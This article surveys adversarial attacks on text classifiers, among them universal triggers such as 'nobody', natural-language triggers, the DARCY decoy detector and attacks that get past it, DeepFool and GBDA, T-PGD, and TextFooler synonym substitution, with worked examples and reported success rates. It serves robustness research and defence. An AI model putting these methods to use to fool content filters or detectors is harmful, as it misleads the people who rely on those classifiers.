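| Entailment | none | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Neutral | none | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

On entailment pairs, the held-out model did as badly as the two models used in the search. DA classified 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions when "nobody" was added, and 94.19% as neutral when "sad" was added instead.

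The explanation lies largely in the training data. Some words turn up in SNLI's second sentences much more often with one label than with the others, and a classifier can learn to rely on them without comparing the two sentences. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures such a link:

PMI(word, class) = log [p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class))]

Suppose a third of all pairs are contradictions. If a word had no link to the label, a third of its uses would be in contradictions and its PMI would be 0. If 90% of its uses are in contradictions, the ratio inside the logarithm is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1.

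"Nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI. Wallace and colleagues then added words with a high PMI for contradiction instead of searching for triggers. DA's accuracy on entailment pairs fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". An attacker with a copy of the dataset could therefore find strong triggers by counting words, without access to any model.

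The original label may no longer be correct after the trigger is added. If the first sentence describes a man playing a guitar, "a man is playing an instrument" follows from it, but putting "nobody" in front may reverse the meaning. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the same problem in fact-checking. In attacks meant to make supported claims look refuted, the best trigger cut the classifier's F1 (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) to 0.014. But 8 of the 18 leading triggers across all attack directions were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody", which also reversed the meaning of the claims. Requiring the altered claim to stay close in meaning to the original made effective triggers harder to find.

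Even without a negation, almost any added detail can break an entailment. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tried 256 random three-word strings on ESIM. The most damaging one cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.76% to 0.36%, and one of their more fluent triggers, "he was jailed", cut accuracy to 0.06%. A person who read "he was jailed" before the second sentence might also decide that the second sentence no longer followed from the first. The near-zero figures for entailment are therefore weak evidence that the classifier is wrong.

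Contradictions are much harder to attack. The five best single words lowered accuracy by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger cannot add the right shared words to every pair, so it rarely makes a pair look like an entailment. An extra word also seldom removes a contradiction. However, Song and colleagues used the same kind of search to find a five-word trigger that cut ESIM's accuracy on contradictions from 79.83% to 13.44%.

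### Which classifiers are vulnerable, and to whose triggers

Li and colleagues compared an LSTM, a CNN and a small network built on self-attention, the mechanism behind transformers. They trained each one with embeddings learned from scratch and with several pre-trained kinds, including FastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere, and BERT, whose vectors depend on the context. They did not adapt the BERT vectors to the task. The table gives the share of texts from other classes that the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen label after a three-word trigger from Wallace and colleagues' search was added. That label was "negative" for the reviews and "Business" for the news.

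| Network | Embeddings | SST | Yelp | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | from scratch | 53% | 55% | 30% |
| LSTM | FastText | 85% | 58% | 20% |
| LSTM | BERT | 43% | 16% | 0% |
| CNN | from scratch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CNN | FastText | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CNN | BERT | 25% | 24% | 4% |
| Self-attention | from scratch | 43% | 15% | 2% |
| Self-attention | FastText | 100% | 98% | 10% |
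| Self-attention | BERT | 16% | 10% | 0% |

The CNNs with ordinary word embeddings failed on every text, probably because CNNs respond to short runs of words, such as triggers. Li and colleagues conclude that self-attention is more robust, but at least for sentiment, their figures support this only for networks without FastText or similar embeddings. BERT's vectors helped all three networks.

Quirks of the training data also matter. One trigger word for AG's News was "quickinfo", apparently a leftover from web links, which occurs 1,813 times in the training set, always in Business items. Another was "Spitzer", the name of a New York attorney general who prosecuted financial firms. In film reviews, "comedy" may have worked for a similar reason. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the three most frequent words in positive SST reviews, excluding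 very common words.

Triggers transfer best between classifiers that share embeddings. On Yelp, Li and colleagues built a trigger against an LSTM with FastText embeddings and tried it on CNNs. It was 80% as effective as a trigger built against the CNN itself when the CNN also used FastText, but it had no effect on a CNN with GloVe, another set of fixed word vectors. On SST, triggers transferred easily between FastText and GloVe models but had little effect on classifiers with BERT vectors.

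BERT is still vulnerable to triggers. Song and colleagues built triggers against an LSTM and tried them on a BERT classifier with over 90% accuracy on SST. Its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on positive reviews and by 51 on negative ones. Triggers built on SST also lowered an LSTM's accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, by 29 points on positive reviews and 18 on negative ones. An attacker can therefore do real damage with triggers built on a substitute model, but cannot count on the near-total success they have against that model.

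### Triggers that read like English

"Zoning tapping fiennes" is nonsense, and a simple filter could catch it. According to Song and colleagues, its words appear an average of 14 times each in the SST training data, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. To make triggers harder to spot, they searched over the inputs of a text generator instead of choosing words one by one.

The generator turns a list of random numbers into a short phrase. The attack adds the phrase to a set of texts, computes how the victim's loss depends on those numbers, and adjusts them to raise the loss. It keeps the numbers within a fixed distance of their starting values, because the generator produces poor English outside that range. Song and colleagues ran this from 256 starting points and picked the phrase with the best balance between damage and fluency. They measured fluency with the language model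 GPT-2.

The table shows the accuracy of their LSTM on SST. Without a trigger, accuracy was 89.00% on positive reviews and 82.57% on negative ones. The last column gives the accuracy with the most damaging of 256 random word strings.

| Reviews | Trigger length | Natural trigger | Wallace and colleagues' search | Best random string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 words | 43.01% | 18.92% | 49.17% |
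| Positive | 5 words | 25.85% | 10.67% | 47.19% |
| Positive | 8 words | 26.95% | 15.51% | 41.58% |
| Negative | 3 words | 19.96% | 9.10% | 32.79% |
| Negative | 5 words | 17.11% | 5.26% | 23.90% |
| Negative | 8 words | 8.55% | 2.85% | 20.07% |

Natural triggers did less damage at every length. They still beat the random strings, though the three-word trigger "but neither the" did so by only 6 points on positive reviews. The random strings are surprisingly strong, and an attacker could find them without gradients by trying them on labelled reviews. On positive reviews, eight-word triggers from both gradient searches did slightly less damage than five-word ones.

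The ban on sentiment words also misses some. For negative reviews, the older search found the three-word trigger "vividly riveting soar", which most people would read as praise. The natural trigger for the same reviews, "combined energy efficiency", is a better example of an attack because it is unrelated to the film.

Song and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge how natural their new triggers and the older ones were, collecting five judgements per item. When workers compared two triggers on their own, they found the new one more natural in 77.78% of judgements and the older one in 10.93%, and were unsure in the rest. When the triggers were attached to reviews or sentence pairs, the figures were 61.16% and 21.69%. In a separate test of single texts, workers called 44.27% of texts with a new trigger natural, compared with 22.84% of those with an older trigger and 83.11% of unaltered texts.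 The new triggers are therefore less conspicuous, but readers still rejected about half of the texts containing them. The workers did not label the texts, so the test gives no evidence about validity.

Arockiaraj and colleagues tried a simpler way to generate grammatical triggers in 2026. They kept Wallace and colleagues' search but accepted only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalised phrases to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. They report that the triggers cut accuracy on positive SST reviews from 91% to as low as 4%.

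This is weak evidence for natural triggers. One of the phrases they found, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", is good English, but it is so negative that a person who read it in front of a favourable review might well call the whole text negative. They did not test this with human readers. The search also added little. The best of their randomly sampled triggers, "pointless sooooo lifeless", cut accuracy to 11%, and a random search with the same grammar and fluency checks cut it to 9%. Song and colleagues' 2020 results remain the better guide to what a natural trigger can do.

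### Hiding a trigger in a long text

A trigger is easier to overlook in a long article than in a one-sentence review. Le and colleagues trained a CNN on about 4,000 articles to detect fake news, and it reached 75% accuracy. Adding three words to the end of each article cut its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. They then asked 78 people to read articles for at least a minute and rate their readability from 1 to 10. The average rating fell from 8.2 to 7.5 for 100-word articles and from 7.4 to 7.0 for 500-word articles. It did not change for 250-word articles and rose slightly for the shortest articles.

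The participants rated readability, not naturalness, so the test leaves open whether three odd words at the end would make a reader suspicious.

### Catching triggers with decoys

Le and colleagues also built a defence, DARCY, which plants decoy words for the attacker's search to find. The search settles on the words that lower the loss most, so the defender creates such words in advance. For each label, the defender chooses a few decoy words, adds them to training texts from the other classes, and gives those texts the decoy's label. If the decoy for "positive" is "queen gambit", the classifier learns to label a negative review positive when it contains those words. An attacker searching for a trigger will then tend to find the decoy or words close to it. A second network monitors the classifier's last layer and flags texts that produce the pattern typical of a decoy.

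When the attacker did not know about the decoys, the detector was almost perfect in most tests and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary texts on average. A more careful attacker can avoid obvious traps by skipping the 20 most promising words at each step. Against this attacker, a detector with one decoy per label caught only 1.6% of attacks on a BERT classifier for SST. Using five decoys per label raised detection to between 85% and 100% across four datasets and two types of classifier.

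The false alarm rate in that second test ranged from 0.1% to 9.3%. At 9.3%, a site that received 10,000 ordinary posts a day would flag 930 of them, which could easily exceed the number of real attacks.

The defence also depends on keeping the detector secret. When the attacker could access it and search for triggers it missed, detection fell sharply, however many decoys Le and colleagues had planted. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) presents an attack designed to get past this defence. Arockiaraj and colleagues instead trained the classifier on triggers directly. Over 100 rounds of attack and retraining, accuracy on negative reviews under attack rose from 3% to 49%, so the attack still worked on about half of them.

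### One shift for every embedding

Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, looked for something universal in a different sense. Instead of adding words, they added the same small vector δ to the embedding of every token in every text. They chose δ to maximise the average loss over N texts, with a limit ε on its length:

max_δ (1/N) Σᵢ J(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

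On SST, a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 82.3% with ε = 0.1 and to 58.5% with ε = 0.2. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the drop depended on the direction of the shift. At ε = 0.2, the shift was still small enough that a token kept 83.5% of its five nearest neighbours in the embedding space on average.

These shifted embeddings do not correspond to any text. Someone who posts a comment can choose its words, but the classifier looks up the embeddings itself, so an outsider cannot add δ. The weakness is inside the model, and an attacker needs a further step to exploit it through ordinary input.

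Gao and Oates tried such a step by finding the real token closest to each shifted embedding and replacing one token in the text. In a test of grammaticality, this changed "the bears sniffed" to "a bears sniffed", and BERT's answer changed from acceptable to unacceptable. The new answer is correct, because "a bears sniffed" is ungrammatical. They print a handful of such sentences and give no success rate.

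## DeepFool on text: crossing the decision boundary in vector space

DeepFool is an attack on image classifiers that looks for the smallest change to an image that gives it a different label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proposed it mainly as a way to measure robustness, since a larger change means the classifier is more robust at that point. An attacker can run the same algorithm on the embeddings of a text, but the resulting vectors, like Gao and Oates's shifted embeddings, correspond to no text. Most of the difficulty lies in turning them into words the attacker can submit.

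### The shortest step to a straight boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where two labels tie for the highest probability, the definition that *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) gives. Take a classifier with two labels that computes f(x) = w · x + b and chooses one label when f is positive and the other when f is negative. Its boundary is the line (or, with more than two dimensions, the flat surface) where f(x) = 0. The shortest route to a line meets it at right angles, which here means moving along w. The distance and the step are:

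distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖

r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) · w

Suppose each embedding has two numbers and f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. For a word at (3, 4), f is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The weight vector w is (3, 4), with length 5, so the boundary is 20/5 = 4 away. The step is −(20/25) · (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which moves the word to (0.6, 0.8), where f is 0.

The two labels score equally on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the step by 1 + η to cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set η to 0.02, which makes the step 2% longer. In the example, the vector ends up at (0.552, 0.736), where f is −0.4 and the label has changed.

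### Curved boundaries and several labels

A neural network's boundary is curved, so one step computed this way usually misses it. DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to that approximation's boundary, and repeats from the new point until the label changes.

Suppose the input is a single number and f(x) = x² − 4, so the boundary is at x = 2. At x = 4, f is 12 and the slope is 8, so the first step is −12/8 = −1.5, which moves x to 2.5. The next two steps move it to 2.05 and 2.0006. Each step gets closer to the boundary without crossing it, which is the other reason DeepFool overshoots. Lengthening the total step by 2% moves x across the boundary, to about 1.96.

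With more than two labels, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary of every rival label and heads for the nearest. If y is the current label and k a rival, the estimate is:

distance to k ≈ |f_k(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖

The class with the nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the second-highest score. If World leads Business by 2 points and the gradients of their scores differ by a vector of length 1, the boundary with Business is about 2 away. If World leads Sports by 3 points but the gradients differ by a vector of length 3, the boundary with Sports is only 1 away, so DeepFool moves the input toward Sports. Because the algorithm determines the new label, an attacker who wants a particular label cannot use the standard version, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out.

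On images, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with the fast gradient sign method on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the length of the image vector, compared with 4.7% for the older method, which they had set to fool the network on 90% of the images. DeepFool's search is greedy, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change.

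### Rounding to the nearest word

The simplest way to turn the altered vectors back into text is to replace each one with the closest word in the vocabulary. Suppose the example's vocabulary has two other words, at (1, 1) and (0, 0). The classifier gives the word at (1, 1) the old label, because f is 2 there, and the word at (0, 0) the new label, because f is −5 there.

| Overshoot | Altered vector | Distance to (1, 1) | Distance to (0, 0) | Nearest word | Label of that word |
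|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | (0.552, 0.736) | 0.52 | 0.92 | (1, 1) | old |
| 10% | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.82 | 0.60 | (0, 0) | new |

Both altered vectors fool the classifier, but only the second still fools it after rounding. A larger overshoot helps the attack survive rounding, but it also moves the vector further from the original word, so the replacement is less likely to be related in meaning.

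Whole sentences add another problem because DeepFool treats all the embeddings in a text as one long vector and tries to keep the total step short, which tends to spread the change over many words. A step of length 4 spread evenly over 20 words moves each embedding by 4/√20, or about 0.89. If every embedding then rounds back to its original word, the text has not changed. Moving one word a long way and leaving the other 19 alone would be a smaller edit for a reader, but it can require a longer step in vector space.

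In a real model, a slightly changed vector easily rounds back to its original token. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives distances between the 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a small version of BERT, measured as the largest difference in any one number of the two embeddings. The closest pair of tokens is 0.030 apart, and the median token is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour. If the attacker measures closeness in the same way, a change of less than half the distance to the nearest neighbour always rounds back to the original token. The attacker could therefore shift every number in a typical embedding by 0.05 without changing the text.

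In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* (2018), Zhitao Gong and colleagues altered the embeddings of IMDB reviews and two sets of Reuters news reports with DeepFool or a fast gradient method, then rounded the results to the nearest words. They report that the new texts differed from the originals by only a few words, and that replacing a single word often changed the label.

Gong and colleagues judged the quality of these texts by Word Mover's Distance. This is the least total distance that the words of one text must travel through the embedding space to become the words of the other, with each word weighted equally. Replacing one word in 20 with a word 5 units away gives a distance of at most 5/20, or 0.25. They found the measure was closely related to text quality, but it is a poor check on validity because replacing a word with a nearby antonym can reverse a sentence's meaning while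 adding very little distance.

### Using the boundary to choose synonyms

An attacker can avoid rounding by using DeepFool only to find the direction of the boundary, then testing real words to see which one moves the text that way. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, divide the victim into an encoder, which turns the whole text into one vector, and a final part that assigns a label to that vector. Their attack repeats these steps:

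1. Replace each remaining word in turn with an unknown word, and see how far the probability of the correct label falls. Choose the word with the largest fall.
2. Look up its synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning.
3. Run DeepFool on the text's vector v, using only the final part of the victim, to find the step r to the nearest boundary.
4. Put each synonym into the text, and run the encoder to get a new vector v′.
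5. Keep the synonym that moves the text furthest in the direction of r, or keep the old word if they all move it the wrong way.

The attack stops when the label changes or it runs out of words. The score in the last step is:

progress towards the boundary = (v′ − v) · r / ‖r‖

Suppose the text's vector is (3, 4) and the boundary is the one from the earlier example. The direction r/‖r‖ is then (−0.6, −0.8). A synonym that moves the text to (2, 3) scores 1.4, and one that moves it to (0, 5) scores 1.0. The second synonym moves the text more than twice as far, but mostly parallel to the boundary, so the attack uses the first.

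The classifier correctly labelled one film review as positive with 96.37% confidence, and the text was 1.56 from the boundary. Replacing "great" with "smashing" in "the script is great" cut the distance to 0.01 and the confidence to 50.12%. Replacing "definitely" with "unquestionably" took the distance to −0.79 and the probability of positive to 15.88%. The negative distance means that the text had crossed the boundary, though the altered review is still clearly favourable.

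Other replacements fit less well. "Ready to bet on alternative energy?" became "Prepare to depend on alternative energy?", which means something different. WordNet lists synonyms for several senses of a word, and the attack doesn't check which sense the sentence uses.

The table compares the attack with PWWS, an earlier synonym attack that uses changes in the correct label's probability, not the decision boundary. The recurrent network is an LSTM.

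| Dataset | Network | PWWS: success | PWWS: words replaced | Meng and Wattenhofer: success | Meng and Wattenhofer: words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 88.95% | 3.59% | 96.12% | 3.19% |
| IMDB | Recurrent | 84.09% | 3.79% | 99.09% | 2.97% |
| AG's News | CNN | 85.95% | 10.01% | 86.49% | 16.33% |
| AG's News | Recurrent | 79.90% | 15.33% | 87.08% | 14.91% |

Using the decision boundary helped most on IMDB, where replacing about eight words in a review of average length fooled the recurrent network almost every time. It hardly helped against the CNN on AG's News, where the attack succeeded half a percentage point more often than PWWS but replaced many more words. The comparison is slightly uneven because Meng and Wattenhofer ran PWWS on 1,000 texts and their own attack on the whole test set.

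Meng and Wattenhofer then showed crowd workers 100 altered texts from each dataset and the 100 originals, with five workers on each task. On IMDB, the workers' majority label was correct for 92% of the originals and 90% of the altered reviews, which is good evidence of validity. On AG's News, the share of correct labels fell from 90% to 81%. Workers also rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a machine had replaced some of the words. The average rose from 2.59 to 3.14 on IMDB and from 2.18 to 3.16 on AG's News. They conclude that people find the altered texts hard to recognise, but the rise of almost one point on AG's News suggests that many workers noticed something.

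The victim models used GloVe's fixed word vectors. The attack as published works only on models of that kind, and the paper leaves BERT for later work.

### Optimising the probability of each word

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) attack BERT and similar models with GBDA, a method that gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model under attack receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If a position has a probability of 0.7 for "good" and 0.3 for "fine", its vector is 0.7 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.3 times that of "fine". Unlike a choice of word, the probabilities can change gradually, so the attacker can adjust them by following the gradient.

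A mixture is still a point between words, and a victim that misclassifies the mixture may classify both words correctly. GBDA deals with this through the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores behind the probabilities and then sharpens the result:

πⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

Here θⱼ is the adjustable score of token j, gⱼ is the noise and T is a temperature. Suppose there are only two tokens, and their scores after adding noise are 2 and 1. At T = 1 the mixture is 73% of the first token and 27% of the second. At T = 0.1 it is over 99.9% of the first. At a low temperature, the search therefore tests points close to real words, and the noise makes it try different words.

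The attacker minimises a sum of three terms. The first is a margin loss, which falls to zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by a set amount. The second is a language model's estimate of how improbable the text is, which favours fluent wording. The third penalises loss of meaning, which GBDA measures by comparing the contextual vectors of the old and new tokens. After 100 rounds of optimisation, the attacker draws complete texts from the probabilities and submits them until one fools the target classifier. Each draw consists of real tokens, so it needs no rounding.

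With at most 100 draws per text, GBDA cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.5% on AG's News and from 93.0% to 1.8% on IMDB. It took about 20 seconds per text. An attacker can also draw from probabilities optimised on a different model, and then needs only the labels that the victim model outputs. Guo and colleagues optimised the probabilities on GPT-2 and, with up to 1,000 draws per text, cut BERT's accuracy on AG's News to 8.8%.

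Some of GBDA's examples on MNLI, a sentence-pair task with the same three labels as SNLI, may not be valid. In one pair that the victim model had labelled a contradiction, GBDA changed "There isn't a fair representation" to "There isn also a fair representation". In another, it changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value". Both changes remove the negation that made the pair a contradiction, so the model's new label may be correct.

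In the human test, people saw an ordinary Yelp text and an altered one and had ten seconds to say which was altered. They were right in 76.06% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They weren't asked for the label, so the test measures only naturalness. GBDA can only replace tokens, and its search is large. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 200-token review has six million scores to optimise, although most successful texts differ from the original in only a few places.

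### Decoding altered vectors with a language model

T-PGD, the attack in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), alters embeddings directly and then uses a language model to turn them back into words. BERT was pre-trained to fill in hidden words, using a final layer that converts the vector at each position into a token. T-PGD passes the altered embeddings through most of a BERT model and applies this layer to the result. By then each vector also reflects the words around it, so decoding can produce a word that suits the sentence, whereas nearest-word rounding uses each embedding on its own.

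T-PGD moves the embeddings in many small steps and decodes them into text after each one. If the decoded text is unchanged or fails to fool the victim model, the next step starts from the altered vectors, not from the decoded words. Movements too small to change a word on their own can therefore add up until the decoder produces a new one. Another loss term keeps the decoded text close to the original, and the attack rejects results that contain antonyms of the original words or fall below a minimum similarity.

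T-PGD computes its gradients on the attacker's own BERT classifier and uses only the predicted label from the victim model. Against another BERT classifier, it succeeded on 97.00% of SST texts and 94.47% of AG's News items. When Yuan and colleagues trained the attacker's model on IMDB instead of SST, the success rate on SST was still 93.30%.

They also tested variants of the method on SST. Replacing the gradients with random changes to the embeddings lowered the success rate to 47.48%. Removing the term that preserves the original wording raised it to 100%, but reduced similarity to the original from 0.92 to 0.79 and led to more grammatical errors.

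The human results make the success rates less impressive. Three judges labelled 100 original SST sentences and 100 altered ones, and were right on 92% of the originals but only 68% of the altered sentences. This suggests that perhaps a quarter of the apparent successes had lost their original sentiment for people as well.

Yuan and colleagues also report much weaker results for GBDA than Guo and colleagues, who invented it. On AG's News, Yuan and colleagues measured a success rate of 77.66% against BERT. In Guo and colleagues' transfer test, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 8.8%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 91%. The two groups probably used different settings, and the gap is wide enough that it is risky to rank the two methods on either paper's figures alone.

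A decoder can also fail to reproduce the original text without an attack. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) trained their own encoder and decoder on AG's News. When they encoded an item about American cyclists winning Olympic medals and decoded the result without perturbing it, they got a report on Indian and Australian cricket. They accepted this reconstruction because both stories are about sports, but it would be useless to someone trying to get a particular story past a filter.

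### Measuring the distance to the boundary

DeepFool was originally designed to measure robustness, which does not require converting the altered vectors into text. The length of its step is an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary, as is the distance to any adversarial example. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) relies on this property for neural networks in general.

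Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to track the distance from inputs to the decision boundary while image classifiers were training. The average distance jumped after the first pass through the training data and then shrank, even while accuracy was still improving. Adversarial training largely prevented the decline. A developer who tracks only accuracy could therefore miss that a classifier is becoming easier to fool.

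Distances in an embedding space depend on the scale of that space, so a margin of 1.56 in Meng and Wattenhofer's film-review classifier can't be compared directly with a margin in another model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues partly dealt with this for images by dividing the step's length by the length of the input. The step's length is also a poor guide to how many words an attacker would have to change.

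*Label Forensics* (2025) describes a related measurement that does convert the changed embeddings back into text. It adds random noise to a sentence's embedding, decodes the noisy embeddings into new sentences and submits them to the classifier. A binary search then finds the largest amount of noise at which a set share of the new sentences, for example 70%, keep the original label. The method doesn't need the classifier's gradients, but it measures resistance to random changes, and a classifier can resist those and still be easy to attack. In Yuan and colleagues' test, choosing the direction by gradient doubled the success rate.

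Counting edits avoids the problem of scale. The certificates of Abad Rocamora and colleagues give a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, measured in character changes, so a developer can compare two classifiers even if their embedding spaces are unrelated. A successful attack on the same text gives an upper bound in the same unit, and the true distance lies between the two.

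## TextFooler: replacing words with synonyms using only scores

TextFooler, a score-based attack from Jin and colleagues, replaces words with synonyms until the classifier's predicted label changes. The attacker has no access to gradients, so they must submit altered texts and compare the scores to find which words matter and which replacements help.

Researchers still use TextFooler, a 2019 attack, as a standard test of robustness. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests a defence against it and two other attacks, partly because the TextAttack library has few attacks newer than 2021. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses TextFooler on BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and Flan-T5 (a text-generating model).

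### The attack on one short review

Suppose a classifier gives the review "never dull and often brilliant" a 0.94 probability of being positive. The scores in this example are invented.

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and submits what is left. Let X be the text, X∖w the text without the word w, Y the original label and F_Y the victim's score for that label. The importance of w is:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w), if the label stays the same

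I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)], if the label changes to Z

| Deleted word | Probability of positive | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.40 (label changes) | 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08 |
| dull | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| and | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| often | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| brilliant | 0.62 | 0.32 |

In the second case, where deleting a word changes the label, the score adds the new label's gain to the old label's loss. This moves words like "never" up the ranking. With two labels, though, the extra term never changes the order, because a deletion that changes the label always lowers the old label's score more than one that doesn't.

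With three labels, the extra term can change which word ranks as most important. Suppose a classifier gives an SNLI pair 0.60 for entailment, 0.20 for neutral and 0.20 for contradiction. Deleting one word changes these scores to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, so the label becomes neutral. Deleting another changes them to 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, and the label stays the same. Deleting the second word lowers the entailment score slightly more (0.22 against 0.20), but the extra term adds the 0.25 rise in the neutral score to the first word's importance, so the first word ranks higher with 0.45.

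TextFooler then removes stop words from the ranking to protect the grammar. This rules out "and", but also "never", the most important word in the review. Jin and colleagues' released stop word list, which TextAttack reproduces, also includes "not", "no" and "nobody", so the attack cannot replace the most common negations. It can still replace "hardly", which is not on the list. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which removes the criticism.

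The attack works through the remaining words in order of importance, here "brilliant", "dull" and "often". For each word it follows these steps:

1. Find up to 50 of the nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding space, keeping only those with a cosine above 0.7.
2. Drop any candidate that is a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and drop it if the new text is too far in meaning from the old one.
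4. Submit the surviving versions to the victim and compare the scores.

The third step measures the similarity between the old and new texts with the encoder described in *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018). In the example, the cosine between the two texts' vectors must be at least 0.88.

| Candidate for "brilliant" | Cosine with "brilliant" | Sentence similarity | Probability of positive | Result |
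|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.93 | passes |
| dazzling | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.81 | passes |
| brilliance | 0.78 | – | – | dropped (noun) |
| bright | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.66 | chosen |
| shiny | 0.73 | 0.79 | – | dropped (meaning) |
| clever | 0.65 | – | – | dropped (cosine) |

None of the three surviving candidates changes the label, so TextFooler keeps the one that lowers the score most. The review is now "never dull and often bright", and the probability of positive is 0.66.

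For "dull", suppose that "boring" lowers the probability to 0.58, "tedious" to 0.44 and "drab" to 0.31. Both "tedious" and "drab" change the label. TextFooler then picks the successful candidate that keeps the sentence closest to the original, even if another has a lower score. If that is "tedious", the attack ends with "never tedious and often bright", which the classifier labels negative although a person would still call it positive. The attack took 12 queries: one for the original review, five for the deletions and six for the candidates that passed the filters.

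The search never recalculates the ranking after a replacement, and it visits each word only once. Both shortcuts save queries, but the attack may miss a combination of changes that would have worked.

### What counter-fitting corrects

TextFooler takes its synonyms from word vectors that Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) developed for dialogue systems in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*. A restaurant assistant has to distinguish "cheap" from "expensive", and ordinary vectors are bad at this. In GloVe's vectors, the nearest neighbours of "east" were "west", "north" and "south", and the five nearest to "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

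Counter-fitting adjusts trained word vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties. The distance d between two words is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors.

- Each known pair of antonyms adds max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two words apart until their vectors are at right angles.
- Each known pair of synonyms adds d, which pulls the two words together.
- Each pair of words that were close to begin with adds max(0, d′ − d), where d′ is their new distance. This keeps the rest of the space roughly as it was.

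Two antonyms with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 0.2 apart and add a penalty of 0.8. Two synonyms with a cosine similarity of 0.6 are 0.4 apart and add a penalty of 0.4.

Mrkšić and colleagues took 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from WordNet and a database of paraphrases, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The adjustment takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Moving one word also moves its neighbours, so the adjustment can correct pairs that are in neither list. Of eight badly misjudged pairs that it fixed, five were unlisted.

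After counter-fitting, the nearest words to "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". Mrkšić and colleagues also compared the vectors with human ratings of word similarity. Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation from 0.69 to 0.74 for the set of vectors that TextAttack's version of TextFooler uses. The average human rater's correlation with the same ratings was 0.78.

Some of the new neighbours are still related words rather than synonyms. For example, "London" and "BBC" are among the five nearest to "British". Each word also has only one vector, so its neighbours mix several senses. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018), which presents an earlier synonym attack using counter-fitted vectors, lists "inclement", "naughty" and "rotten" as neighbours of "bad". A critic might call a film "rotten" but wouldn't call it "inclement". All three neighbours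 are adjectives, like "bad", so only the sentence check can remove the ones that don't fit.

*RL-ATTACK* (2026) instead criticizes attacks like TextFooler for choosing replacement words by external rules that ignore the particular victim model's weaknesses. Other attacks get their replacements from a language model, which can use the surrounding words.

### The thresholds in the released code

TextAttack's maintainers rebuilt TextFooler from its published code and found that the code sets the minimum cosine similarity between the old word and the new one at 0.5, while the paper gives 0.7. At 0.5, the list would have kept "clever", which the example excludes because its similarity is 0.65. The published results probably come from the 0.5 threshold.

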